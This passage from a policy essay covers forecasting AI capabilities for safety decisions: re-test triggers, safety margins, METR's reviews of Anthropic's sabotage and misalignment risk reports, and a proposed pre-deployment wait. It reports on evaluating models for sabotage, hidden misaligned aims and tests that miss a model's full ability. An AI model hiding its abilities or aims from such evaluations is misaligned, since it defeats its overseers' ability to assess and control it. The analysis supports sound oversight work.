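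The code sets no minimum accuracy for these estimates. Its closest requirement is that safety margins allow for improvements in ability after the assessment, for tests that fail to bring out a model's full ability, and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore leave a wider margin. This principle is right, but a company can apply it only if it records its past forecasts and their errors.

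Several other provisions keep companies from relying on an assessment after its evidence is out of date. Companies must run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by time, training compute or stage of development. They must also list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their case for a model's safety, and update the report if one occurs. For their most capable models, they must send an update at least every six months, with some exceptions. If METR's latest doubling time of about 110 days continued to hold, AI time horizons would more than triple in six months, so the other triggers matter more than the six-month deadline.

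The European AI Office receives these documents largely unredacted, while the public gets summaries at best. The office will therefore have dated forecasts by several companies about their own models, which independent researchers lack. If it scored them against what happened, it could estimate the error rate that other users of AI forecasts are missing. It may not have the staff to do this. The experts who led the drafting warned that nobody at the office was responsible for scanning the frontier of AI development, and they asked for a technical foresight unit.

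### Re-tests and margins in company policies

AI companies' policies have used both compute and time as triggers for new tests. Future of Life Institute (2025) compares the policies in force in November 2025 with the EU code. Anthropic's May 2025 policy required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months of improvements in training and prompting had accumulated. Effective compute counts better methods as extra computing power, so they can trigger an assessment even when actual compute stays the same.

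Google DeepMind's September 2025 safety framework relied on early-warning tests with an alert level set below the dangerous one, so that the alert would go off if a model might reach the dangerous level before the next round of tests. The first version, in 2024, aimed for new tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of further training. OpenAI's first draft framework, in 2023, called for tests at every doubling of effective compute. Its April 2025 version instead required them for each new frontier model and for significant changes to an existing one, which leaves more to the company's judgement.

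Companies have also taken precautions without proof that a model was dangerous. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to prevent the model from helping with weapons because it could no longer clearly rule out that risk. OpenAI did much the same with ChatGPT agent that July. Both choices fit the decision rule, under which doubt justifies precaution when safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm.

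### From a range of dates to a re-test date

A forecast that gives a range of dates also determines when to test again. Testing becomes worthwhile once the chance that a model has reached the dangerous level exceeds the threshold for the test. That date is the 10th percentile of the forecast if the threshold is 10%, and the 2nd percentile if it is 2%. So a developer should plan from a date at the early end of the range and subtract the time it needs to respond from that date.

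In the worked example for a time horizon of 160 hours, the estimated dates ranged from 114 to 643 days ahead, with a central estimate of 489. Suppose the company needs 45 days to install safeguards. If it plans from the early end, 114 days, it should test again by day 69. If it plans from the central estimate, it would wait until day 444.

After each test, the company can recalculate the longest safe interval:

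interval = doublings still needed × shortest credible doubling time − response time

A company can shorten the wait between tests as its model nears the dangerous level, which a fixed schedule doesn't allow. If the shortest credible doubling time is 89 days and the company keeps a margin of half a doubling, it can wait 133 days before the next test when its model is two doublings below that level, and 44 days when it is one doubling below. At half a doubling, it should install the safeguards without waiting for another test.

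The same calculation gives the size of a safety margin. If the company tests every 60 days and needs 45 to respond, its models can improve for up to 105 days after a test that gave no alert, which is 1.18 doublings. To respond before the horizon reaches 160 hours, the company must set the alert at about 71 hours. If the true horizon could be twice the measured one, the company must set it at about 35 hours.

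### Assurances about Anthropic's models

A company needs much stronger evidence to assure the public that a model is safe than to justify another test. Anthropic's published risk assessments and METR's reviews of them show how hard that stronger evidence is to get.

Some of these assurances extend beyond the models Anthropic had tested. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic also applied this argument to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that the newer ones are unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning harmful aims that tests have missed. It lists as a limitation that abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

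Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument in METR's October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low as of July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

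An assurance that depends on a system's limited ability is partly a forecast of how long the limits will last. The August report covered models as of 15 July. The October review appeared 97 days after that date, by which time AI time horizons would have nearly doubled at the latest rate. The review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, although it made no redactions. The reviewers could check more than readers of the public version could, but their review was much less than an independent test.

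In November METR also reviewed the section on AI that automates research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In an earlier review (METR, 2026), it had found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

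The disagreement over the early warning was largely about whether research had doubled in speed. Brinsa (2026) recounts in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic's public report described a large speed-up in research, but less than a doubling. In the unpublished version that METR read, Anthropic's central estimate was only slightly under a factor of two, and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

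A value of 1.97 is 1.5% below the threshold of 2, while METR's interval for its own later estimate of the speed-up ran from 1.3 to 3. A measurement this uncertain can't show whether the company was above or below the threshold. A company with a real safety margin would have treated the threshold as crossed well before its central estimate got so close. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it.

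METR ran into a similar limit when it tested Claude Mythos 5 before release. It gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do (METR, 2026). It concluded from the trend, and from a little extra information from Anthropic, that the model was probably unable to automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That may well have been correct, but METR had to extrapolate because its tasks were not hard enough. The extrapolation would be ample evidence for closer monitoring, but it is weak assurance that the model lacked this ability, because a model well above the trend might have got similar results.

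### Amodei's proposed wait

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a different way to rely less on forecasts. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlines a law that would require a company to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The outline also includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

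The wait is attractive because it begins after the model exists, so evaluators can examine the model itself and don't have to extrapolate its abilities from smaller ones. An observed jump in strength triggers the wait, regardless of anyone's estimate of the danger. Extrapolation remains necessary only for the next model.

If each month of waiting costs $100 million and the wait would prevent $5 billion of damage, as in the earlier example, the threshold for waiting is 4% for 60 days and 6% for 90. The benefit depends on what evaluators can learn in that time. METR's two autumn reviews appeared 97 and 113 days after the date of the models they covered, so evaluators would have to work faster. Someone must also define "much stronger" with a measure that still works for the newest models.

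David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would help established companies and hurt their rivals. The plan's origin is a reason to look closely at whom the wait would burden, but it doesn't show that the wait would fail to reduce risk. A rule that applied only to much stronger models would mainly burden the leading companies, including Amodei's. Outside testing and mandatory assessments could be harder on smaller companies.

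### The case for strict standards and for loose ones

If governments accepted only forecasts with a known error rate, they would have almost none to use. The few frontier companies release a limited number of comparable models each year and often change their methods between releases. Collecting the 59 independent successful forecasts needed to show a failure rate below 5% could take many years, and the models would change too much in that time for the early cases to count. Sarma and colleagues warn that even annual assessments will be too slow if transformative abilities arrive in the late 2020s. They compare AI forecasts to the scenarios that defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely those scenarios are.

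The opposite danger is that people trust a weak forecast because it comes with a number. A figure such as 1.97 looks like a measurement, and an official who sees only that may not learn how many judgements went into it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no settled methods exist for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Cotra finds it hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a period of months.

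Each argument is right about different decisions. The complaint about strict standards is strongest for steps that take little effort and can be reversed, where waiting for proof can do far more harm than a false alarm. The complaint about loose standards is strongest for claims that a model is safe and for restrictions that could last for years. Cotra's proposal that companies and evaluators publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can helps in both cases, because outside scientists then don't have to rely on anyone's overall judgement. Secrecy about training methods will limit how much they can publish, as METR's redacted assessment shows.

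A small first step can turn into a policy with much larger consequences. A 60-day delay that officials renew five times lasts about a year, though the forecast behind it may have justified only 60 days. Drug regulators deal with this problem by making a company confirm its extrapolated shelf life with new data. Governments could likewise require stronger evidence for each renewal.

### Requirements graded by use

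The scheme below combines the decision rule with the legal and medical standards. No court, regulator or company has adopted it, and reasonable people could set the thresholds differently.

| Use of the extrapolation | Examples | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lead | Publish a face; run an early re-test | A stated source, target and method, and no good reason to think that the lead will mislead people more than it helps |
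| Precaution | Extra monitoring; a short delay | A dated forecast with a range, a comparison with a simple baseline, and a date for review |
| Restriction | A lasting block on a release or training run | A known error rate over a similar gap, data that independent analysts can check, and direct tests if the system exists |
| Assurance of safety | A statement that a model is safe to release | Direct tests that set an upper limit on the risk, a safety margin, an outside review, and conditions under which the assurance lapses |

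Under this scheme, police may publish an age-progressed face only after considering whether the old photograph would work better alone. They may never treat a resemblance as identification, and they need a separate check before acting against anyone.

Whoever wants to rely on an extrapolation should have to supply the evidence for it. That means the government for a lasting restriction, and usually the company for an assurance that a model is safe. Often the evidence is too poor to justify either, especially if nobody has trained the model yet. When it is, the government and the company can still agree on tests and short delays, and on what result would end them.

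An assurance of safety should never rest on an extrapolation alone. An extrapolation can help evaluators choose what to test and show how soon an assurance will go out of date. But a forecast that a model will probably lack a dangerous ability still leaves a small chance that the model will have it, and that small chance is what matters for an assurance. In the invented release example, the chance of harm had to be below 0.1%. A company could show that with about 3,000 independent trials in which nothing went wrong, if the trials resembled real use.
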